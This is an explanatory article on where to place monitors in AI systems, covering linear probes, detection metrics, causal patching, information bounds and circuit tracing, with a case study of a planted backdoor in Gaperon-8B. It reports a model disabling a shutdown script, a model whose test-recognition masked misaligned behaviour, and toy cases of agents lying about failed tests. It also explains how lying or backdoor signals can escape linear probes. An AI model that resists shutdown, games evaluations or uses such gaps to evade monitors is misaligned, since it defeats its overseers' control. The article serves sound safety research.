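# Monitoring the handoff points between an AI system's processing stages

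## Stages, handoffs and monitors: the basic terms

AI monitoring is the automatic checking of an AI system while it works. A monitor reads some trace of the system, such as its text, its actions or the numbers it computes internally, and flags anything that looks like misconduct or error. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell, from the evidence available, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Today the monitor is usually another language model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

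An AI system turns input into action in stages. A processing stage is a run of computation that does one recognisable job, such as a band of layers inside a model or one agent in a team. A handoff point is where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. One idea in AI safety is to put monitors at these points instead of trying to follow everything that happens between them.

### One prompt through a language model

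Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent model continues with "Austin". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token's position is its place in the text. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then keeps one running vector per position, which researchers call the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model in which this vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3.

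A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the streams of earlier positions into the stream of the current one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, transforming what it finds there and often supplying stored facts. Each part adds its result to the stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

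h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_out = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the stream on entering the layer and h_out the stream on leaving it. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, all layers communicate through it, and information stays in it until some layer deletes it.

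At the start, the streams above "Dallas" and "is" each encode little more than the word itself. The model predicts the next token from the last position alone, so information about Dallas has to get there, and attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Attention looks only backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model also works out an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced this example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that internal features for "Dallas" became active, then features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The numbers a model computes internally while processing an input are called its activations.

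After the final layer, a fixed matrix converts the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function then turns the scores into probabilities, and the software samples one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text to produce the next one.

### Three scales of handoff

The smallest handoffs lie inside a single run, between bands of layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers used an instrument that translates activations into words. It returned mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, abstract concepts in the middle, and the next word in the last few. The researchers locate a "workspace" in the middle band, made up of representations that the model can report and reason with. Each band passes the whole set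 of residual streams, one vector per position, to the next.

Those vectors are crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculated that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are about 100 neurons before the stream for each of its dimensions, and about 100 after it. They expected this crowding to make the activations unusually hard to interpret. The stream at a single position may also be incomplete, because later layers can still fetch information from other positions. A handoff point is a bottleneck only if all the information relevant to a behaviour must pass through it.

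A model that reasons in writing also hands results from one step to the next as tokens. Given the Dallas question, it might write "Dallas is in Texas" before naming the capital, which passes on the intermediate result in plain English instead of as a pattern of numbers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats such tokens as "interpretable bottlenecks" and measures the longest chain of computation that a model can run between them. Attention at later positions can also read the activations of earlier ones, but only at the same depth in the model, so a result that emerges in the last layers can get back to the early layers only as a written token.

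The largest handoffs are between agents. AISI's primer notes that current systems use tools, browse the internet, run code and collaborate with other agents. When a planning agent writes "tests pass, deploy it" to a coding agent, the coding agent receives those words in its prompt but none of the planner's activations. An operator can log every such message, but the log will contain only what the planner wrote, which may be much less than what it computed.

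### How a linear probe works

A monitor can read the text passed between agents or between written steps, but within a single run it has only vectors. The simplest tool for reading these vectors is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations without changing the model. To build a probe for dishonesty, a researcher runs answers labelled honest or dishonest through the model and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. A fitting procedure then finds the list of weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups. Another method, which needs less computation, subtracts the average "honest" vector from the average "dishonest" one and uses the difference as w.

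To read the probe, multiply each activation by its weight, add up the products, and add the constant:

score = w·h + b

Suppose the stream had only three numbers, and training gave w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −1. An answer with activations h = (3, 0.5, 2) scores 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Another with h = (1, 1, 2) scores 1 − 2 + 1 − 1 = −1. With a threshold of 0, the monitor flags the first answer and passes the second. A real probe on Gaperon-8B does the same sum over 4,096 numbers, which takes very little computation compared with running the model.

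The threshold is a choice, and detection metrics describe what follows from it. Here are nine invented cases, sorted by score.

| Case | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lies about a failed test | bad | 2.6 |
| Agent conceals that it deleted a file | bad | 1.9 |
| Agent writes a story with a lying character | harmless | 1.2 |
| Agent invents a reference | bad | 0.8 |
| Agent reports a failed test | harmless | −0.1 |
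| Agent overstates how much it checked | bad | −0.4 |
| Agent summarises a contract | harmless | −0.7 |
| Agent translates a letter | harmless | −1.5 |
| Agent adds two numbers | harmless | −2.0 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. At a threshold of 0, the monitor flags three of the four bad cases and one of the five harmless ones, so its recall is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 catches every bad case but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. At a threshold of 1.5, there are no false alarms, but the monitor catches only two of the four bad cases.

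AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the bad case scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

A monitor can have a good AUROC and still be useless, because AUROC does not depend on how rare misconduct is. If a service handles a million requests a day and one in ten thousand is bad, the toy monitor with a threshold of 0 would catch 75 of the 100 bad requests and flag almost 200,000 harmless ones. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day.

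### Reading a property and finding a cause

A probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses that information.

Patching means replacing an activation with one from another run and watching the output. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the swapped activations must have changed the answer.

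Kulumba and colleagues put numbers on this kind of test. Gaperon-8B contains a harmless backdoor, planted during training: a three-word Latin phrase, nine tokens long, switches its output from English to French. The researchers ran the model once with the phrase (the "clean" run) and once with noise in place of the phrase's token vectors (the "corrupt" run). They then repeated the corrupt run with a single activation restored from the clean one. For each run they took the logit difference LD, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, and computed

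recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) × 100%

If the clean run gave 6, the corrupt run −4 and the patched run 3, recovery would be 7/10, or 70%. In the actual experiment, restoring the output of the last layer's MLP recovered about 62% of the effect. In the early layers, where the model assembles the phrase, no single attention head recovered more than about 3%.

Ablation does the opposite, removing or corrupting an activation in a run that shows the behaviour to test whether the behaviour needs it. Corrupting the last position at any layer of Gaperon-8B stopped the switch to French. It also damaged the model's ordinary abilities, as expected, since every next-token prediction comes from that position. A successful ablation therefore does not by itself isolate the behaviour. A failed ablation is even weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the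 behaviour may survive when the model holds the same information somewhere else.

Either probe accuracy or causal influence can be high while the other is low. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an object-counting model that uses image patches as tokens. In the middle layers, the patches containing objects influenced the model's answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count from those patches accurately, but the patches no longer influenced the answer, probably because attention had by then stopped carrying information from them to the position that produces the answer.

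The French backdoor is the more worrying case for monitoring. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences, and the probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. When the text contained the Latin phrase, the probes classified it as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, even though corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the French output. Those layers therefore still carried the signal, apparently in a direction that the probes did not measure. Kulumba and colleagues are cautious about the direction, because the ordinary French direction was poorly defined at those depths and their geometric check was inconclusive.

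Probes and models sometimes rely on the same features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model's true-or-false answer. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer substantially more than ablating an equal number that ranked high only on the probe list.

This matters less for raising an alarm than for explaining a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that a merely correlated signal may be acceptable if the correlation holds on new data, but warns that a probe can easily pick up an accidental pattern because activations have so many dimensions. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage, but not as grounds for judging a model safe. Choosing where to put a monitor requires both kinds of test, because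 ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a particular point, but only a probe or some other reader can show that the misconduct can be read there.

### Where to monitor

The question is whether safety monitoring should focus on handoff points or needs to cover more of the computation and, if handoffs are enough, which ones to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) notes that monitors may use actions or activations, and that the company has so far also relied on chains of thought.

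One approach is to monitor the internal handoffs, on the argument that whatever shapes an action must first pass through some narrow point. No single founding paper makes this argument, and its parts come from several authors. A more demanding approach is to trace the full mechanism behind a behaviour as a circuit, a map of the components involved and the connections between them. This is in the spirit of Elhage and colleagues, who compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The approach closest to current practice is to read what models write, both their reasoning and their messages to one another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this alongside existing safety methods, but concedes that it will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

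## The case for monitoring handoffs

The case for monitoring internal handoffs starts from a theorem about information. Let X be the input to a system, Y its output, and Z a set of intermediate values that every path from X to Y runs through. Such a set is a cut. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Z is a cut, the data-processing inequality applies:

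I(X;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

The proof is short. The information that X and Z together carry about Y can be split in two ways:

I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X)

The vertical bar means "given". Because X affects Y only through Z, knowing X adds no information about Y once Z is known, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. The last term, I(Z;Y|X), cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Y).

Suppose half of all prompts contain a hidden trigger, and a coding model inserts a security hole exactly when the trigger is present. The trigger carries one bit of information about whether the output will have the hole, so the handoff point Z must carry at least one bit about the hole, however the model processes the trigger on the way. Anything in the input that affects the output is present at Z, and a monitor there can raise an alarm before the model produces the output.

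Monitoring Z also doesn't require understanding how the model computed it. A model might falsify a test report because the user hinted that the tests had to pass, or because a web page contained an instruction to do so. Tracing the mechanism would require mapping each of these routes separately. If every route produces the same pattern at Z, one probe covers them all, including routes that nobody has discovered.

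Training should also tend to preserve the format in which layers pass information to each other. Suppose one direction in the residual stream encodes "this claim is false" and thirty later components read it. A training step that changed how earlier layers write that direction, without changing those components to match, would damage everything that depends on them. A linear probe has a fair chance of finding the information that attention and MLPs can use directly, because they begin by multiplying the stream by a matrix, much as a probe does.

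### Where the cut lies in a transformer

The inequality holds only if every path passes through Z. The residual stream at the last position is not a cut at a middle layer, because later attention can still add to it. If "Texas" is in the stream above "Dallas" at layer 16, a monitor that reads only the last position at that layer will miss it, and attention can still copy it to the last position at layer 20.

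Everything that passes from the earlier layers to the later ones at a middle layer is in the residual stream, taken across all token positions. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens in a model with 4,096 numbers per position, that is about 41 million numbers, or about 82 megabytes at 16 bits each. The prompt itself fits into about 21 kilobytes, since 17 bits are enough to specify each token in a vocabulary of about 128,000. The residual stream therefore has almost 4,000 times as much room as the prompt needs, so it is not a narrow bottleneck.

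The final position alone forms a cut for the next token only after the last attention layer, when only an MLP and the final matrix remain. By then, the stream mostly encodes the next word, and the guarantee covers only that word. If a model is about to write a false report, its next token may be "The", and whatever will produce the lie two sentences later need not affect that choice. The monitor has to run at every token because, for the following token, attention at the new position can read the old positions at every depth, including depths below the monitor.

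Some newer models lack even the 41-million-number cut. In a standard transformer, an early result is either in the current stream or gone. A design called Attention Residuals, from the team behind the Kimi models, replaces the stream's running sum with a weighted mixture of earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as

a_l = α_{l,0}·v_0 + α_{l,1}·v_1 + … + α_{l,l−1}·v_{l−1}

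where v_0 is the original token vector, the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights α add up to 1. A result from layer 3 can then reach layer 30 without appearing in what layer 16 receives. A cut has to include every stored output that later layers can read, and the full version of the design, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, must keep all of them. Halfway through a 32-layer model of this kind, with an attention output and an MLP output per layer, that makes 33 vectors per position, or about 1.35 billion numbers for the same prompt.

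A version that stores less adds outputs together in blocks and keeps only the sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model that uses blocks of eight outputs, or four full layers. In the 32-layer example, the halfway cut would shrink to five vectors per position, about 205 million numbers. A monitor could still cover all five vectors, but only if its designers knew that the current layer's input was not enough.

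### How much of the cut a behaviour uses

A given behaviour may depend on much less than the formal cut. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) tested this by replacing the activations of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer with random vectors of the same length. Three open models named capital cities as accurately as before when the replacement was made in roughly the top 30% of layers, but accuracy fell close to chance when it was made lower down. Another experiment used the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and swapped in the activations for "France" from another prompt. The answer changed to "Paris" when the swap was made below the top third of the model, and stayed "Rome" when it was made above that point. For this question, then, the last position is nearly a cut well before the final attention layer.

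The result weakens as the answer draws on more of the text. When the models summarized news articles, random replacement substantially lowered the scores of two of the three. On questions about a paragraph, Mistral-7B matched its normal performance only when the researchers left almost all of its layers alone. A long agent transcript probably resembles these tasks more than it resembles a question about Italy.

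Arithmetic gives the clearest example of a narrow handoff. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B add three numbers and answer in a single token. For roughly the first half of the layers, they substituted averages that gave each position no information about the other numbers in the sum. They then let information pass from the other positions to the last one in just two middle layers, after which the model had to compute the answer from the last position alone. This restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. With the same restrictions, it kept only 71% of correct answers for multiplying two numbers and 31% for sums of the form A − B + C. The experiment shows only that the narrow route is sufficient, since the full model may also use others.

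Ben-Artzy and Schwartz had found the opposite for arithmetic. When they skipped attention in the upper layers of Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, its accuracy fell to chance. Part of the difference may come from the method. Skipping attention removes each position's link to the first token, which Mamidanna and colleagues always kept because removing it alone wrecked performance.

Sometimes no single position holds the information at any layer. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a task, such as putting words into capitals, followed by a new case. A simple probe at the last token of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy. But replacing the activations at that token with those from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers, and setting them to zero in a middle layer did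 not hurt its performance. The model switched only when Cheng and Zhang replaced activations across all the example answers together. At layer 8, this worked in up to 96% of trials for one pair of tasks, but in only 17% on average across all 56 pairs.

A monitor can easily read the many copies, but none of them is a bottleneck. The model depended instead on the start of the new case, where added noise cut accuracy by 53% to 100% in the first 15 layers. The probe was right at most 83% of the time there, so a developer who chose the monitoring point by probe accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one.

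These experiments still point to a rough order of events. *For What Reason?* (2026) found it again in sentences joined by "so" or "yet". Swapping activations at the joining word changed the model's output when done in early and middle layers, and swapping them at the last position did so in somewhat later layers. The remaining layers only passed the decision on. A monitor for one narrow behaviour can use such an order, but a general monitor cannot rely on it because other behaviours may not follow it.

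### Presence and readability

Even a true cut guarantees less than it appears to, because the prompt is also a cut. Every path to the output starts there, so the inequality gives no reason to prefer a middle layer to the raw text.

Later layers also keep nearly everything about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformers, under mild assumptions about initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last position. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts across several models and found no two with the same vector. They also built an algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time to recover a prompt from the activations at all positions of one layer. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without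 an error, in 28 seconds on average. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is present even when a probe fails to find it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to the computation needed to recover the text. The presence of information is therefore a very weak test for monitoring. If the last vector identifies the prompt, one could use unlimited computation to recover the prompt, run the model again and reconstruct everything it computed. A better test is how much a monitor can extract with a practical amount of computation.

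Information can be fully present in a handoff even though a probe can't read it. Suppose a handoff contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the model represents a claim as true and 0 if it represents it as false. The second is 1 if the model asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it. The model is lying when the two numbers differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR).

| Represents the claim as true (z₁) | Asserts the claim (z₂) | Lying? |
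|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

A linear probe computes w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b and flags positive scores. To flag both lies, it needs w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To pass both honest cases, it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. Subtracting the average honest vector from the average lying one does not help either, because both averages are (½, ½) and the subtraction gives zero.

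One extra step solves the problem. The formula

z₁ + z₂ − 2·max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1)

gives 1 for both lies and 0 for both honest cases. An MLP in the next layer can compute it easily, so the model could act on a distinction that no linear probe at this handoff can detect.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this difference into a definition. They measure information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use. For a handoff Z and a property M, such as lying, the usable information is

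I_V(Z→M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M|Z)

Here H_V(M|Z) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when given Z, and H_V(M) is the lowest without Z. The penalty for each case is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor assigned to the correct answer. The four cases in the table are equally likely, so the best predictor without Z assigns 50% every time, for a penalty of 1 bit. The best linear probe that outputs probabilities also assigns 50% every time, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If V includes predictors with the extra step above, the penalty can fall to zero and the usable information rises to 1 bit. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information.

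Usable information can increase when data is processed, so it does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard public-key cipher. With unlimited computation, anyone can convert between the encrypted text and the plain text, so both carry the same mutual information about anything else. But a reader with realistic computing limits learns almost nothing from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but make little of it usable.

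This removes the guarantee but gives a better reason to look inside the model. If a harmful request is worded innocently, the model has to infer what the user wants before it can comply. After several layers of processing, a simple probe may be able to detect that intention, even though it could not have done so from the token vectors. Later layers can also convert information back into a form that the probe misses, and something like this may explain why probes failed on the French backdoor described earlier.

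Enlarging V allows more flexible probes, but these generally need more labelled cases, because the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for estimating usable information from a sample grows with the complexity of V. A powerful enough probe could also compute the property from traces of the prompt. That may be fine for raising an alarm, but it would be poor evidence that the model had computed the property.

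### Monitoring without a full explanation

Researchers who defend parts of this position mostly do so on practical grounds, without the theorem. A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, argues that probes perform about as well as strong text classifiers and hold up better under attack. It also finds that the two kinds of monitor make unrelated errors, which is a reason to run both. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) supports the claim about efficiency more than the claim about accuracy. In its matched comparison, specialised text monitors were the most accurate, but probes came fairly close with much less computation. A probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* estimates saves six orders of magnitude of computation.

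Google DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes the broadest case for working without a full explanation. Its mechanistic interpretability team had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. Near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach to the team, partly because features overlap in the same dimensions and models often compensate when a researcher ablates a component, which makes the results harder to interpret. The team now picks a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, tries the simplest methods first, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

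Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The method was useful even though they had only a very incomplete understanding of how the model recognised a test. This is close to the second argument for handoffs, although the researchers changed an activation rather than just reading it.

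In a companion post, Google DeepMind recommends probes as a low-compute first layer of monitoring and more intensive investigation only for the cases they flag. The post also compares the sentences in a chain of thought to residual-stream activations, since both are intermediate states on the way to an output. However, it does not argue that monitors belong at bottlenecks, and its preference for simple methods can mean not using activations at all. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's chain of thought and concluded, without needing to examine its activations, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they clarified in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

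One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from the curiosity-driven work behind most great discoveries. The post accepts that part of the field should do such work, and reports disagreement within the team about how much. For someone choosing a monitor now, it matters more whether the monitor catches cases unlike those in its training data. The pragmatic position has a weakness here, because a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a benchmark and fail on strategic deception, as the post itself warns.

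The same weakness limits the second argument for handoffs. A probe can be trained without knowing the routes to Z, but its training examples have to represent them. If every labelled lie came from a model that was told to lie, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) notes that a probe can take very little compute to run but may need a lot of labelled data, because the meaning of activations can't be read directly. Collecting examples is usually easier than mapping mechanisms, but there are none for misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

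The argument from shared formats is the most speculative. A forum comment, *I sort of think of activation oracles as "chain of thought monitoring"*, makes a version of it. An activation oracle is a model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. According to the comment, if a model has some general-purpose way of reasoning internally, its activations should have a general structure that an oracle can learn. The oracle would miss much of what the model computes but might detect whatever uses that general-purpose reasoning. The comment describes this as an open empirical question and acknowledges that simple methods with no access to activations currently mostly do better in auditing tests.

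Even if the argument is right, a format that works for thirty components inside the model may not work for a probe outside it. The format may also change between versions, because further training can change the components that write and read it together.

The case therefore depends on facts about particular models. The first is whether, for a given type of misconduct, the information narrows at some point from millions of numbers to something a monitor can cover. The second is what information bypasses that point, whether through attention to earlier positions, direct reads of earlier layers, or a note that an agent saves to a file and opens later. The third is whether a monitor that is practical to run can recognise the misconduct there, and whether it still can after further training or when the model has an incentive to hide it.

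## The case for tracing the whole mechanism

A good score on test cases does not show why a monitor works, as with the lie detector that may only have learned to detect instructions to lie. Supporters of full mechanistic understanding therefore think a monitor is trustworthy only if its designers know how the model produces the signal and what the model does with it. Designers need the first to predict which situations will set off the monitor, and the second to tell whether the misconduct could happen without the signal. If the signal is only a by-product, further training could remove it and leave the misconduct in place.

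Barez and colleagues, who accept probes for triage, hold a milder version of this view. After an alarm about deception, they would use interventions to check whether the alarm was false, and trace the mechanism to learn why the model deceived. They consider mechanistic methods most necessary for guarantees that must hold on untested inputs, and for verifying that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only show that it has one. A monitor that has never raised an alarm poses the same problem, because there may have been no misconduct or the monitor may be unable to detect it.

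### How circuit tracing works

The best-known tracing method for large models comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from the difficulty that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using "features", which are mostly inactive and tend to respond to one recognisable concept each. At each layer, the transcoder reads the residual stream x and computes the feature activations

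a = JumpReLU(W_enc·x)

where W_enc is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then predicts the output of the MLP at layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_l = W_1→l·a_1 + W_2→l·a_2 + … + W_l→l·a_l

Training penalises both errors in these predictions and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

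To explain the model's response to a particular prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes". The input to every feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where w_s→t is the strength of the connection between them. Suppose that, for the Dallas prompt, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 1 = 3 from a "capital" feature, and 1 from an error node. The features explain five-sixths of its input, and the remaining sixth has no known origin.

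Together, these contributions form an attribution graph that runs from the prompt to the next token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software prunes the graph to the parts that most influence the answer, and researchers group similar features by hand. The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, which may differ from the model's own, so researchers check it by suppressing features in the real model and seeing whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

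### How much it explains and what it costs

The strictest test replaces every MLP with the transcoder and runs the result as a standalone model. For an 18-layer research model, the version with the largest transcoder matched the original's next token on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded any on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

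Attribution graphs explain more because the error nodes stop mistakes from building up. In one representative graph, features rather than error nodes supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer all the way back to the prompt. Pruning reduces how much a graph explains. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the important input, while the default version, with 55 nodes, accounted for 70%. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which introduced tracing tools for open models, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

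The unexplained part of the computation is systematic, because the method takes attention patterns as given and so cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. When a multiple-choice question asked in what year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model determined which option was correct. Anthropic has since worked on this gap, and its *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 method for adding attention to the graphs.

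Another failure is more serious for monitoring. The model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, but the researchers could not trace why, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They had half expected this, since the transcoder had been trained on little text of that kind. The method therefore works worst on the inputs a monitor most needs to trace, because attackers deliberately look for unusual ones.

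A second shortfall appears when researchers try to explain the last part of a behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) studied a standard task in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In an ordinary model, a circuit of moderate size reproduced 85–90% of the behaviour, but reproducing the rest took a much larger one. The gains from enlarging the circuit did not level off in the same way in a model trained on adversarial inputs, so the difficulty depends partly on how developers train the model.

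Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, although researchers can reuse it for every later prompt. Reading the graphs takes a long time even after pruning, and each graph explains only one token. Explaining a 10,000-token agent transcript would therefore require 10,000 graphs, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers still struggle to summarise a computation that unfolds over many tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to detect written reasoning that misrepresents the computation, but it traces only selected tokens.

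Barez and colleagues also sketch a monitor that would build a circuit at every token and halt the model if the circuit contained a dangerous chain of features. The obstacles they mention include the millions of features to choose from and harmless reasoning that looks suspicious. At present, tracing is more useful for investigating a model or checking a monitor than for watching every request.

### The argument for full understanding

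*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of tracing the whole mechanism. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It compares behavioural testing to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment yields a few bits of information and the overall picture may mislead. It compares tracing the mechanism to using a real debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

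Gao's other argument is about future models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can predict when it will stop working. Developers who do know can judge which changes would break it, or at least get some warning. Gao believes that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough. A probe at a handoff is open to this criticism if its designers know only that it scored well.

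In 2022, researchers explained the Mary-and-John task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLPs. The essay reports that Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a researcher can often understand the whole circuit in a day. The team also uses a somewhat harder test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over general training text instead of over examples of the task.

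However, those small circuits come from new models the team trained to have sparse connections. Gao guesses the technique can be extended to existing models. Every current method scores zero on researchers' strongest measures of understanding, so the field uses weaker ones. The essay's next large goal is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018.

One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person can hold all the detail in an AI system. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. A well-supported answer is more realistic but still hard to reach, because models compensate for ablated components. The reader also asked how aiming only for well-supported answers would differ from pragmatic interpretability. The objection to complete understanding seems right, but Gao's claim that more understanding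 makes failures easier to foresee could still hold. The reader still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to future systems.

Another reader thought ambitious work was more promising in the long term because optimising against a warning signal rewards models that hide it, whereas developers who understand the cause might be able to correct it directly. The reader also suggested that ambitious methods might be harder to evade, but offered no experiment to support this.

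Partial understanding of a model might make people less careful than no understanding. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, though the circuit could be in the other 70%. Gao's argument is therefore a stronger case for tracing as a research programme than for relying on any existing map.

### Tracing the French backdoor

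The French backdoor in Gaperon-8B is a good test of these arguments because a single study mapped a circuit, tested a bottleneck and found a probe that missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues added the Latin trigger phrase to the end of English prompts. The model then scored French tokens a median of 5.5 higher than English tokens, compared with 0.7 lower without the phrase and 0.5 lower when the phrase's nine tokens were in random order.

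The order of the three words hardly mattered as long as each word stayed intact. Five of the six possible orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. The model apparently recognises each word separately and then adds up the results.

The researchers divide the circuit into three phases:

| Phase | Layers | What patching found |
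|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 3–7 | Many attention heads gather the phrase into the last position. The top ten together recover about 20–25% of the effect. |
| Transmission | 8–30 | The signal remains at the last position. No MLP here adds to it. |
| Readout | 31 | The final MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. |

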